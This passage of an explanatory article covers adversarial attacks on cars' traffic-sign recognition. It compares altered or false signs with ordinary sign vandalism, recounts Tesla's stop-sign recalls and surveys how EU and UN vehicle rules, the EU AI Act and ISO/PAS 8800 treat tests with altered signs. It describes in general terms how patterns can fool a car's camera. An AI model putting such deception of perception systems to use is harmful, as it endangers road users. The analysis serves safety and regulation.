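Failures to stop fully at stop signs have led to recalls in the United States. In 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because its "Full Self-Driving" test software rolled through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph when it detected no other traffic nearby. The software had recognised the signs, and Tesla had designed it to roll through them. In 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars, partly because the software could enter a junction with a stop sign without stopping completely, or fail to respond enough to a change in the speed limit. Tesla corrected both problems with software updates. A witness who sees a car roll past a stop sign can't tell whether the camera missed the sign or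 the software was designed not to stop.

### Altering a sign or removing it

Ordinary vandalism of road signs has killed people with no neural network involved. In Florida in 1996, three teenagers died after driving through a junction where the stop sign was down. A jury convicted three people of manslaughter for removing it, though an appeal court later overturned the convictions.

An adversarial pattern differs from such vandalism mainly in whom it misleads.

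| What the attacker does | What a person sees | What the car's camera reads | What could correct the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes or covers a stop sign | No readable sign | No sign | A map, or a driver who knows the junction |
| Puts up a realistic sign with a false limit | The false limit | The false limit | A map, or a driver who doubts the limit |
| Adds a pattern that fools the camera | The real sign with odd marks | No sign, or the wrong one | A map, or any attentive driver |

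In a car with an attentive driver, the pattern is the least dangerous of the three, because the driver can still read the sign. Removing the sign is also more reliable, because it works on every make of car, whereas most of the patterns Wang and colleagues tried on production cars failed.

People are less likely to report the pattern than a missing sign, so it may stay in place until a vulnerable car arrives. This matters most for driverless cars. An attacker could also target one model while the rest of the traffic behaves normally, provided the pattern doesn't transfer to other models.

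A driverless car that misses a stop sign may still avoid a crash because, as Ismail points out, it would detect crossing traffic and brake. But a building or a parked lorry can stop the car from seeing the other vehicle in time, and this safeguard does not help with a false speed limit.

### What the rules require

No rule in the table is known to require a test with adversarially altered signs. Several could still oblige a manufacturer to consider them.

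| Rule | Subject | Test with altered signs |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2021/1958 | Speed assistance | No; the test signs must be in good condition |
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle cybersecurity | No set test; depends on the risk assessment |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance | None known |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | None known |
| UN Regulation 185 | Fully automated driving | None known |
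| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | No set test; does not apply directly to cars |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | No set test; voluntary |

The EU has required intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in new types of vehicle since 6 July 2022 and in all new vehicles since 7 July 2024 (Council of the EU, 2021). According to ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, drivers must be able to override every type of ISA and switch it off for the current journey. In cars that limit their own speed, pressing the accelerator harder overrides the system, and manufacturers may not require drivers to press it all the way down. ISA comes back on the next time the driver starts the car.

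The regulation also forbids the speed control from slowing the car by more than 3 metres per second every second. If a car travelling at 100 km/h responded to a false 50 km/h sign, it would need at least 4.6 seconds to slow to that speed, which gives the driver some time to react. If the false limit were too high, the driver would lose a warning but would still control the speed.

To be approved, the car must display the speed limit within two seconds of passing a test sign. The test uses at least three different signs, none of them significantly damaged, including by vandalism, or even partly covered. On a separate drive of up to 400 km on public roads, the displayed limit must be correct for at least 90% of the distance overall and at least 80% on each of three types of road. The signs on this drive must meet the same conditions, so a car that fails only on damaged signs can still pass.

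One part of the approval test may make false signs harder to reject. The car's map must not show the positions of the test signs at the start, because ISA has to recognise temporary signs at roadworks. A car that ignored every sign not on its map would fail unless it received the information another way, such as from other vehicles. Manufacturers therefore need a more selective check, like the one based on the type of road.

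UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. The threats listed in its Annex 5 mostly concern servers, wireless connections, software updates and physical ports. The list does not name altered road signs. Its entry on interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors might cover a deceptive sign on a broad reading, but it fits jamming better. Manufacturers must also assess any other relevant risk, which could include altered signs.

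Approval authorities can check one another's work under this regulation. According to guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rules, an authority should share its cybersecurity information at least 14 days before granting a first approval so that other authorities can comment. Because the exchange is between authorities, the public does not learn from it whether a manufacturer considered altered signs.

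The UN has separate rules for driving functions. Regulation 171 covers assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways and similar roads. The Council of the EU listed both, but not Regulation 155, for possible amendment in June 2026.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving at that meeting. The rules do not cover driver assistance systems, and officials expect them to enter into force in January 2027. One version, Regulation 185, allows participating countries to recognise each other's approvals, but a parallel version, which the United States and China supported, has no such provision.

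GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the parallel version. Manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system can drive safely. An approval authority could reasonably ask how the safety case covers altered signs. Manufacturers must also monitor vehicles in use and store safety-relevant data. This should make an attack on a driverless car easier to reconstruct than one on an ordinary car with ISA.

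Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only one of these provisions that explicitly addresses "adversarial examples", which it describes as inputs designed to make a model err. It requires high-risk AI systems to have measures against them where appropriate. The Act exempts vehicles covered by EU type-approval law from most of its direct requirements, but the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. Article 15 could therefore lead to a test with altered signs, but only through a change to vehicle law.

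ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, gives manufacturers a method for arguing that AI in a vehicle is safe. The method covers work from choosing training data to monitoring on the road. The document has no legal force of its own, and each manufacturer decides which tests its argument needs.
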